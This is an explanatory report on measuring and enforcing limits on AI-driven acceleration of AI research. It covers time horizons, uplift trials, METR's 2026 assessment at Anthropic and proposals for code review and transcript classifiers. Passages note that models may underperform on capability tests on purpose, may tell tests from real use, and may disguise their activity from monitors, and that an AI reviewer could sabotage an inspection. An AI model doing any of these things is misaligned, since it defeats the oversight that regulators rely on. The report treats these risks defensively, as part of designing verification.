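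### Time horizons

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so METR converts them into human time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

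chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of ten-hour tasks and 20% of 160-hour tasks.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can keep working. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could do them in parallel.

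In early 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. By November, according to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

The individual figures are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. When METR (2026) expanded its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. The November suite includes much longer tasks, but most of its human times are also estimates.

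Suppose a law banned the internal use of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Opus 4.6 would probably be under the limit, since the best estimate of its time horizon is 12 hours, but the confidence interval runs from far below the limit to nearly three times the limit. If the law required proof with 95% confidence, neither the company nor the inspector could prove which side of the limit the model was on.

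The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Time horizons are therefore better suited to setting a limit on the speed of progress than on how capable a model may be.

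Even for speed, the choice of base period matters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are nearly equally hard for AI, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. If the base period covers the years when models passed through that easy stretch, progress in those years will look faster than it was, and the acceleration factor since then will be too low.

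Models also do worse on companies' own work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI acknowledged this in November. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looks at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, and compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's trend. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations were roughly nine hours and six hours, which is 33 and 41 times higher.

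Part of this gap may arise because METR's human testers are new to each task, whereas an employee who knows the code might finish the same job in a fraction of the time. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat a time horizon of a week as evidence that a company can hand over a week of its researchers' work to AI.

### Trials with and without AI

To measure how much AI speeds people up, researchers can randomly decide who may use it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up. The slowdown is specific to the tools of early 2025, but the developers' misjudgment is one reason METR distrusted Anthropic's staff survey.

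METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table shows its results and those of a smaller experiment from November 2026.

| Experiment | Comparison | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | AI allowed or forbidden | Tasks took 19% longer with AI | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | AI allowed or forbidden | Tasks took 18% less time with AI | 38% less to 9% more |
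| Late 2025, new developers | AI allowed or forbidden | Tasks took 4% less time with AI | 15% less to 9% more |
| November 2026 pilot | Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 | Work went 1.8 times as fast with Fable 5 | – |

METR (2026) warned that the late-2025 results were unreliable and that the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI.

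Holding back tasks from an experiment can hide most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If she holds back four of the five tasks that AI helps with, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 11 with AI, so the saving appears to be 8%.

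Developers who used agents could also no longer say how long each task had taken, because they would start an agent on one task and work on something else while it ran.

The pilot in the last row, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided several of these difficulties. Everyone had AI and worked on the same task, speeding up a script for further training a model. METR randomised only which AI model people used. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

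An inspector could repeat this experiment with a company's newest internal model and a public one, and nobody would have to work without AI. But it measures only how much better one model is than another on a single task that is unusually easy to score.

### Taking AI away from whole teams

An inspector would most want a larger experiment, in which the company picks some of its research teams at random, takes away their AI tools for two months, and compares their progress with everyone else's. METR has considered a version that randomises developers instead of tasks. Developers could then no longer choose which tasks to hold back, but more of them might refuse to take part. A government could deal with refusals by making participation a condition of the company's licence.

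A controlled experiment would provide the most direct evidence of whether AI is speeding up a company's research. It would also measure the loss from giving up AI agents, which Clymer and colleagues' definition of automation compares with the loss from laying off half the researchers.

The cost would be large but not unreasonable. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research and takes AI away from 20 of its 200 teams for two months. Those teams would normally spend about $17 million in that time. If AI doubles a team's output, the company loses half their work, worth about $8 million. If AI quadruples output, it loses about $12.5 million. A company racing its competitors might worry more about the delay, especially if the teams drawn included the one preparing its next model.

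The answer would still be imprecise, because some teams achieve much more than others. Suppose output typically varies between teams by a factor of about 1.65 either way. If teams with AI produced twice as much as teams without it in the trial, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 1.6 to 2.5. Having each team spend one period with AI and another without it would narrow the interval but disrupt every team.

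The trial would also miss or distort several things:

- Teams without AI would still be using code and tools that AI wrote earlier, which makes AI look less important than it is.
- Researchers who are out of practice at coding by hand would be unusually slow at first, which makes it look more important.
- Two months is long enough to count experiments but often too short to tell which of them were worth running.
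- Staff would know which group they were in. If a large effect might lead a regulator to restrict their work, teams with AI would have a reason to take it easy.

Most seriously, the trial would cover only work that belongs to a team of people. If agents ran a line of research with no people on it, there would be no team to take AI away from, so the result would omit the company's most automated research.

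Chan and colleagues suggest comparing three groups: people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. If AI did as well alone as with people supervising it, an inspector would have reason to doubt that the supervision was adding much.

### Working backwards from results

An inspector can also start with how quickly a company's models are improving. If they are improving twice as fast as usual, but the company's chips and staff have grown at the usual rate, something else must be responsible. One possible explanation is that AI is doing the research.

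Tracking AI progress requires a measure that can still show improvement after models reach top scores on existing benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI uses a statistical model to estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each benchmark that best fit all the scores. It can then compare models tested on different benchmarks, and add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones.

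In September 2026 Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, above that trend.

A single overall score doesn't show differences between skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering, which matters more for automating research. Published scores for the same model can also differ. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points, but Epoch AI's newsletter later gave it 169. That three-point difference equals about eleven weeks of progress at the usual rate, so a legal rule would have to name one version of the index.

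Suppose a company's best model gains 14 points instead of the expected seven in six months, with no unusual growth in declared chips or staff. The company may have automated its research beyond the limit. But a researcher may have had a very good idea, or the company may have bought better training data, tuned the model to the benchmarks, or trained it on a competitor's outputs. It may also have used undeclared chips, which would be a different violation.

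The odds calculation from the flagged-firm example applies here. Suppose one company in ten breaks the limit, and such a jump happens at 60% of companies that break it and 20% of those that don't. Seeing the jump triples the odds of a violation from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability from 10% to 25%. That is high enough to justify asking for the logs, but far too low to justify a penalty.

Scher similarly concludes that if such tests were used to police a halt in AI research, an unexplained gain would show only that further investigation is needed. Nobody can say with confidence which gains are unexplained, because we cannot yet predict well what a given amount of computation and research will produce. The method also fails if the developer hides the model.

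Chan and colleagues propose measuring how much less computation a company needs each year to reach a fixed score. If it needed a third as much this year as last, its methods became three times as efficient. A bigger training run can't have caused that gain, but more experiments could have, so an inspector would still need to know how many chips the company used for research.

One measure can also show a jump when another doesn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a case from December in which OpenAI's perplexity figures broke from their trend but the Epoch index did not. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. Researchers at METR suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs to work through a problem, which perplexity doesn't capture. This is still a hypothesis, and a company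 accused based on one measure could point to the other.

An inspector's conclusions also depend on which models the inspector can see. METR drew on unreleased models when it estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could suggest a single step up.

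### Why a low score proves little

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the examiner gave it too few attempts, poor tools or unclear instructions. Scher states that setting an upper bound on a model's capabilities isn't currently feasible.

A test can miss what a model can do for a company because the company can make many more attempts. Suppose a model solves a research problem 1% of the time. An examiner who runs it six times, as METR does, has a 94% chance of seeing only failures. A company that runs it 500 times has a 99% chance of at least one success, which is enough if a computer can check the answer. OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and an inspector is unlikely to have that much computing power for a test.

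The model might also fail on purpose. Another study in METR's *Notes*, from November 2026, found that recent models are getting better at distinguishing tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because the setting looks fake. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may hold back on capability tests too. METR uses automated monitors to detect deliberate underperformance, but finding none doesn't prove that the model was trying.

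A legal cap would give companies a reason to want low scores. At present they like to publish high ones, which attract customers and recruits. Under a cap, a company could train its model to do badly on the official tests, or put little effort into getting it to perform well. An inspector could train a copy of the model on similar tasks before the test, which may reveal skills it wouldn't otherwise show. A low score after this training is more convincing, but someone else might still find a way to get a higher one a month later.

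An inspector can therefore show that a company has broken a cap on the capability of models in internal use, but a company can't prove that it has complied. If the company had to meet a high standard of proof, the cap would in effect ban it from using any advanced model. If the inspector had the burden of proof, a company could pass by making its model seem less capable than it is.

A workable rule would set the capability limit well below the level that worries the government, to allow for skills the tests miss. The company would have to give the inspector every internal model and the tools its own engineers use with it, and the inspector would repeat the tests whenever those tools improved. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, so the law would also have to say whether staff may use a new model while it is being tested.

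The law could also treat real work as evidence of capability. If a model planned and ran a project by itself, according to the logs, then it can do such work even if it scored poorly on the test. Another option is to limit what goes into a model's training data. Scher suggests that a treaty might require developers to keep computer code below 5% of the training data and require models to have low scores on tests of AI research. An inspector could check that percentage without finding out everything the model can do, if the developer hands over the real training data. Scher also discusses restricting chips to approved models.

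## METR's assessment inside Anthropic in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure from inside Anthropic how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the change was due to AI. No outsider is known to have come closer to inspecting the automation of AI development at a frontier company. Although METR had no legal powers and there was no legal limit to enforce, it ran into most of the problems an inspector would.

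### The terms of access

Anthropic invited METR to carry out the assessment, and METR accepts no payment for its evaluations (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic did let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026), or about 28 weeks of one person's time. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

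Anthropic could refuse any request and could redact non-public information from the published report. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR also had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR relied on the scores that Anthropic supplied for unreleased models. It never ran those models and did not ask to. That is a reasonable shortcut when the company has no cap to evade. Under a cap, an inspector would have to repeat at least some of the tests, with the precautions against deliberate underperformance described in the last section.

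METR obtained the date when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, a record that would be useful in any inspection. Outsiders usually date a model from its public launch, but staff may have been using it for months by then, and some models never launch. With the internal dates, METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline.

### Comparing two slopes

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It calculated the acceleration factor by dividing the yearly point gain of Anthropic's models after October 2025 by their yearly point gain before then.

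dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and put Anthropic's recent trend at about 29 points a year. METR's main estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, so the earlier trend would have been about 15 points a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
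| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the same figures for every row except the third, which comes from Bot Mutiny and Lorica.

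The confidence interval understates METR's uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is assumed to be distributed. METR found that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa, so the data can't show which one is right.

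METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would be a reason to trust the 1.4 less.

The graph might also show a jump instead of a lasting change of pace. If a company makes one exceptionally good model and then returns to its old rate of improvement, a line through the later scores will still be steeper for a while. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had in the spring of 2026, could have been such a jump, and the public models alone don't rule that out. The newer unreleased models were evidence for a lasting change, because they continued to score well above the old trend.

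Both explanations can be partly true. When dprkay used an AI coding tool to fit a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later gave 1.69. These are an amateur's fits to a few points on a published graph, but they show that an estimate near 2 depends partly on treating the whole rise as a change of slope. The commenter guessed that the factor had been about 1.5 for much of 2026 and had only recently reached 2.

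All these figures concern "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks whose answers a computer or another model can grade. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objected that developers now train models specifically to produce answers a computer can check, so scores on such tests can rise without improvement in the other abilities that research needs. He cited an experiment in which agents tackled the research questions of unpublished conference papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering but were bad at recognising that an approach had failed. METR agreed that the link between its figures and wider abilities was uncertain. It also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, with models scoring near the maximum.

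### How METR judged AI's part

METR looked for the cause of the acceleration by first ruling out alternatives, and was confident that it did not come from faster growth in training compute. But dprkay noticed that compute could still have had an effect, because a company whose compute grows at its usual rate could put an unusually large share of it into one model.

Hiring was harder to rule out. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned it, and one of them thought it was probably the biggest factor. Another researcher favored a different factor unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

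Other interviews suggested that AI was a factor. One researcher said that before AI, some experiments were never run because each would have taken a day or two to code. With AI, staff were trying many more ideas. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, staff voted with emoji on how much faster Anthropic's best internal model made their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times, according to Brinsa. METR gave the polls little weight because respondents had barely thought about their answers.

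A poll answer of 12 and a measured factor of 2 may be compatible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from a doubling of overall progress to the speed-up in labour that it would require:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. For example, if methods normally account for two-thirds of progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.
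2. Better methods need both labour and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important and the supply of chips is unchanged, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, which is 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up in labour must keep growing to maintain the new pace. This brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times.

Cotra was surprised by how well this matched the polls, but the match can't show that AI caused the acceleration, because the calculation assumes that it did. The result also varies with the assumptions. Under Redwood Research's formula, given earlier, a labour speed-up of only about 5 would double progress, and a speed-up of 12 would nearly triple it.

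METR ultimately judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It called this estimate substantially uncertain. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about the answer. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

A lawmaker would have to define "80% of the acceleration". If the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2, the natural reading is that AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI, the rate would then have risen only to 1.2, and AI's contribution alone would have raised it to 1.8.

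The most detailed objection to METR's attribution came from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. In 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering, the score of the best available model began rising about twice as fast as before. Nobody attributed this to AI agents, which were then too weak to help much. The scores of Anthropic's models began rising faster only in late 2025, and the change was about as large as OpenAI's. Anthropic may therefore have begun the same kind of large-scale training a year later than OpenAI, with AI contributing little.

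METR also thought that factors unrelated to AI were important in late 2025, but it disagreed with nostalgebraist about why the fast pace had continued. OpenAI's faster pace also continued for a long time without much help from agents, so the continuation of Anthropic's doesn't settle the question. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are among the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

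### A legal limit of two

Suppose a law had barred companies from improving their models more than twice as fast as in the base period, with METR as the inspector. METR's main estimate, a 1.9-fold speedup, is just under that limit, but the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the uncertainty follows a lopsided bell curve that fits those three numbers, there is about a 40% chance that the true speedup was above 2.

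If the law had required 95% confidence, Anthropic could not have proved that it was below the limit, and METR could not have proved that it was above, so whichever had the burden of proof would have lost. On the same evidence, Anthropic would have had to stop or slow down if it had to prove compliance, but could have carried on as before if METR had to prove a violation.

Based on the index alone, there is a 60% chance that the company complied, so on the ordinary civil standard of just over 50% it would win whichever side had the burden of proof. But METR's overall judgement, which drew on more than the index, was "about twice". Taken literally, this makes a violation as likely as compliance, so the burden of proof would decide the case on the civil standard too.

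The table also covers a law that counts only acceleration caused by AI. If AI causes 80% of any acceleration, the total factor must exceed 2.25 before AI's part exceeds 2.

| Evidence put before the court | Chance of a violation | If the standard is "more likely than not" | If the standard is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | About 40% | The company wins | The side with the burden loses |
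| METR's overall judgement | About 50% | The side with the burden loses | The side with the burden loses |
| AECI, counting only acceleration due to AI | About 20% | The company wins | The side with the burden loses |

Any error in the 80% figure makes the last row too favourable to the company or too harsh, and METR gave no range for that figure.

In a real dispute, the company's expert could choose an analysis that gave 1.1, and the inspector's expert could choose one that gave 2.9. Both might fit the data equally well, which would leave a court no statistical reason to prefer either. The law would have to specify in advance which models to include and how to fit the trend, much as tax law specifies how to value an asset.

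The distance between the limit and the estimate matters as much as who bears the burden of proof. If both sides accepted the main analysis, an inspector could have used the same data to prove that Anthropic exceeded a limit of 1.4, and Anthropic could have used it to prove that it was below a limit of 3. A law could therefore set two limits. For example, a company might have to open its records and explain the rise if the estimate was above 1.5, but face a penalty only if the inspector could prove a factor above 2.

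Another option is to wait for better data, since each new model makes the slope more certain. But if Anthropic was moving 1.9 times as fast as before, in another year of measurement it would make as much progress as it used to make in nearly two.

A court might also decide that 40% is enough. By the earlier formula, stopping a company that has a 40% chance of being in violation is the better choice if a missed violation would be more than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful stop. Supporters of a limit presumably think a missed violation would be far worse than that. If so, they should ask for a lower standard of proof or for the company to bear the burden, because an ordinary burden on the inspector would defeat the purpose of their rule.

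The case would have been different under a limit on what AI may do without people. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change. So Anthropic might have been at or over a limit on speed while people still directed its most important work.

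### The threshold Anthropic set for itself

Anthropic already has a rule much like this one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety commitments, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, the threshold requires that overall capabilities are progressing, or that Anthropic expects them to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

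The word "plausibly" sets a low standard of proof for the cause. METR's guess of 80% would easily meet it, even with the doubts above. The first condition is stricter than a plain doubling, because it compares current progress with the fastest earlier period. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and warned that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the past. If Anthropic progressed faster in some earlier period, the factor under its policy would be lower than METR's.

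In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic also lowered its confidence in this assessment because its tests were saturating.

Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below 2, according to Brinsa. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

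The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false. But a company with the burden of proving it was below 2 might have persuaded a regulator with the public sentence, and could hardly have done so with the private one. An inspector who has to rely on published summaries will tend to see the estimate without the doubts.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November alongside the main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR had accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's previous risk report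 but found its evidence inadequate.

That same week, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. No outside body settles this disagreement, because the threshold is part of a company policy and Anthropic itself judges whether it has been met.

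METR's verdict on the July models also came 16 weeks after the date it concerned. At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 30 weeks. To enforce a legal limit, an inspector would need at least a provisional finding much sooner.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers learn that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but they can't examine the analysis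 behind that finding or see how much each stage of training had sped up.

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for its scaling policy, wrote after publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions would make METR's work hard for outsiders to verify, but defended them, saying the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up.

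Anthropic's reason for withholding the details is serious as well as convenient. If it has found a way to double its pace, publishing the method could speed up its competitors, which is the opposite of what a limit is for. But the same reason would justify keeping secret nearly everything an inspector needs to explain an acceleration. METR recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

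Publishing the evidence in full might not have settled the matter either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain. The METR team was not unanimous about the doubling. Outside experts with the same evidence might have narrowed the disagreement or found a mistake, but they might have been just as divided.

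Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted that without redactions there would have been no report. But he wanted Congress to see the full version, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that it subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give lawmakers evidence that METR has seen but may not discuss. A court deciding whether a company had exceeded a limit would need the same access, because the index alone isn't enough to decide that.

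### Doubts about an invited evaluator

In September, before the assessment was finished, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei named METR as an example of the outside evaluators he wanted to embed in AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was too close to the company and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had.

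On METR's closeness to AI companies, Gyges could quote METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment and declined an offer, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

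Salvaggio called METR's report "commissioned" by Anthropic. The word suggests that Anthropic paid for it. METR does not accept payment, though Anthropic did choose its evaluator. Salvaggio also pointed to the timing. METR published the report two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, in an offering that aimed to value the company at $1.4 trillion. A finding that AI is rapidly improving Anthropic's products could appeal to investors.

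Some evidence counts against the suspicion that METR produced the result Anthropic wanted. METR criticised Anthropic's public report for understating the acceleration, and a company that wanted to exaggerate the acceleration would be unlikely to understate it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration before they began. He also notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, so METR's figure was not far from the company's own. METR may still have had a subtler bias in how it weighed ambiguous evidence, which outsiders cannot check because of the redactions.

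A legal limit would reverse the company's incentive. The company would want a low factor, so it would have good reason to make the base period look fast and recent progress look slow. It would also control most of the records that could expose this. Anthropic had no such motive in 2026, so its cooperation is weak evidence of how a regulated company would behave.

The assessment supports Gyges's point about authority. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic cancelled the planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR could report the cancellation but not prevent it. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, a risk that an inspector with a legal right of entry would not face.

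Even if a law gave inspectors the authority, they would still be short of staff. A team of the same size that spent eleven weeks at each of five companies in turn would take more than a year to return to the first.

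## Inspecting code, model logs and chip workloads

METR saw what Anthropic agreed to show it. An inspector with a legal right of entry could examine the code, the agents' transcripts and the chips directly. No team of people could review all of this, so most proposals have software do the first review and report only what is relevant to the rule. This also keeps the rest of the company's work private.

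### Twenty-eight mechanisms

Several of the checks discussed so far come from Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify a ban on AI research, sorted by target.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI review of code, full-time auditors, monitoring software on work devices, advance registration of research plans |
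| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of inference, classification of workloads, chips limited to approved models |
| Spread of the technology | 3 | Limits on building or sharing models that can do AI research, and on sharing algorithms and data |

Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. AI review of code ranks first among the twelve mechanisms for declared organisations. Among the five for declared chips, review of training code ranks first and limiting chips to approved models ranks last. Scher expects automated methods to work best at declared companies, because a person need only get involved when something looks wrong. But the checks on chips still need a lot of research.

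The catalogue is designed for a ban on certain research. Checking a limit on automation also requires knowing whether people or AI did the work, which several of these mechanisms can't show.

### Reviewing code

Scher proposes having an AI system screen all production and research code at a declared company, and possibly its experiment logs and research documents. The system would output only findings relevant to the rule. For example, it might report that a file contains a new training algorithm without showing the inspector the algorithm.

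Programmers have long used automatic checkers, and AI reviewers such as Claude Code Review and Cursor's Bugbot are becoming more common. They mostly look for bugs and security flaws, but Scher thinks developers could adapt some of them for inspections. It would be harder to convince an outsider that the review covers all the code, and that the AI reviewer is competent, hard to manipulate and not sabotaging the inspection. An inspector would do better not to rely on a model built by the company under review.

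False alarms would take up much of the inspectors' time. Suppose a company merges 20,000 changes a day and 20 of them break the rule. A reviewer that catches 90% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the other changes would flag 18 breaches and about 200 permitted changes. Checking them all at 15 minutes each would take about 55 hours, a full day's work for seven inspectors.

Code also looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. A file that implements a banned method is strong evidence by itself that a company broke a ban on certain research. But an inspector checking a limit on automation can use the file only to decide where to look next, such as the transcript of the agent that wrote it or the record of who approved it.

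Scher also describes a narrower review. Companies would submit the code for every training run above a certain size on a monitored cluster, and inspectors would look for relevant methods that nobody knew about before the restrictions began.

This works because small experiments are much easier to hide than large ones. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new algorithms in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. Unless the large cluster is hidden too, a method developed in secret would show up in a large run before it could make much difference.

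Under a limit on automation, inspectors could use this review to ask where each new method came from. Suppose a training run includes twelve changes since the last one. For each change, the company would have to show who proposed it, which experiments supported it and who decided to include it. If two of the twelve came from experiments that an agent chose and nobody reviewed, the inspector would have found AI-led research without reading the rest of the company's code. The company could reasonably bear the burden of proof here, because the list of changes is short and inspectors can use the submitted code to check that it is complete. Inspectors would miss automation that leaves the method unchanged, such as an agent keeping a run going overnight.

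Training data is harder to review. Researchers have proposed ways to verify that particular data went into a particular model, but Scher does not consider them ready for use. If they were ready, a rule could cap the share of AI-generated training data, which would directly limit one kind of automation.

### Monitoring what models write

Agents' transcripts contain the most direct evidence of automation. They show what a person asked for, which experiments the agent chose and whether anyone corrected it. Scher proposes running classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) on all inputs and outputs of a company's models, including their use of tools.

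Many AI companies already use classifiers to catch prohibited uses of their models. Scher expects it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the prohibited uses, but hard to prove to an inspector that the classifiers cover all inference. Inference also needs relatively few chips, so this check would provide high confidence only if it covered nearly every relevant cluster.

To enforce a limit on automation, a classifier would have to determine whether a transcript shows AI development and who was directing it, and both can be unclear. A script that loads data faster could serve a customer's product or the next training run, and the agent writing it may not have been told which. The boundary between an AI that collaborates (AL3) and one that leads (AL4) is a matter of judgement, so a classifier would reproduce the judgement of whoever labelled its examples. It would also miss decisions people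 made outside the transcript. If two researchers argued about an experiment for a week and then gave the agent a one-line instruction, the transcript would make the agent look more independent than it was.

Classifiers make mistakes, and a user or a model may disguise what it is doing, so a single flag is weak evidence. Totals can be more reliable, because an inspector can read a random sample of transcripts, measure the classifier's error rates and correct for them:

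true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

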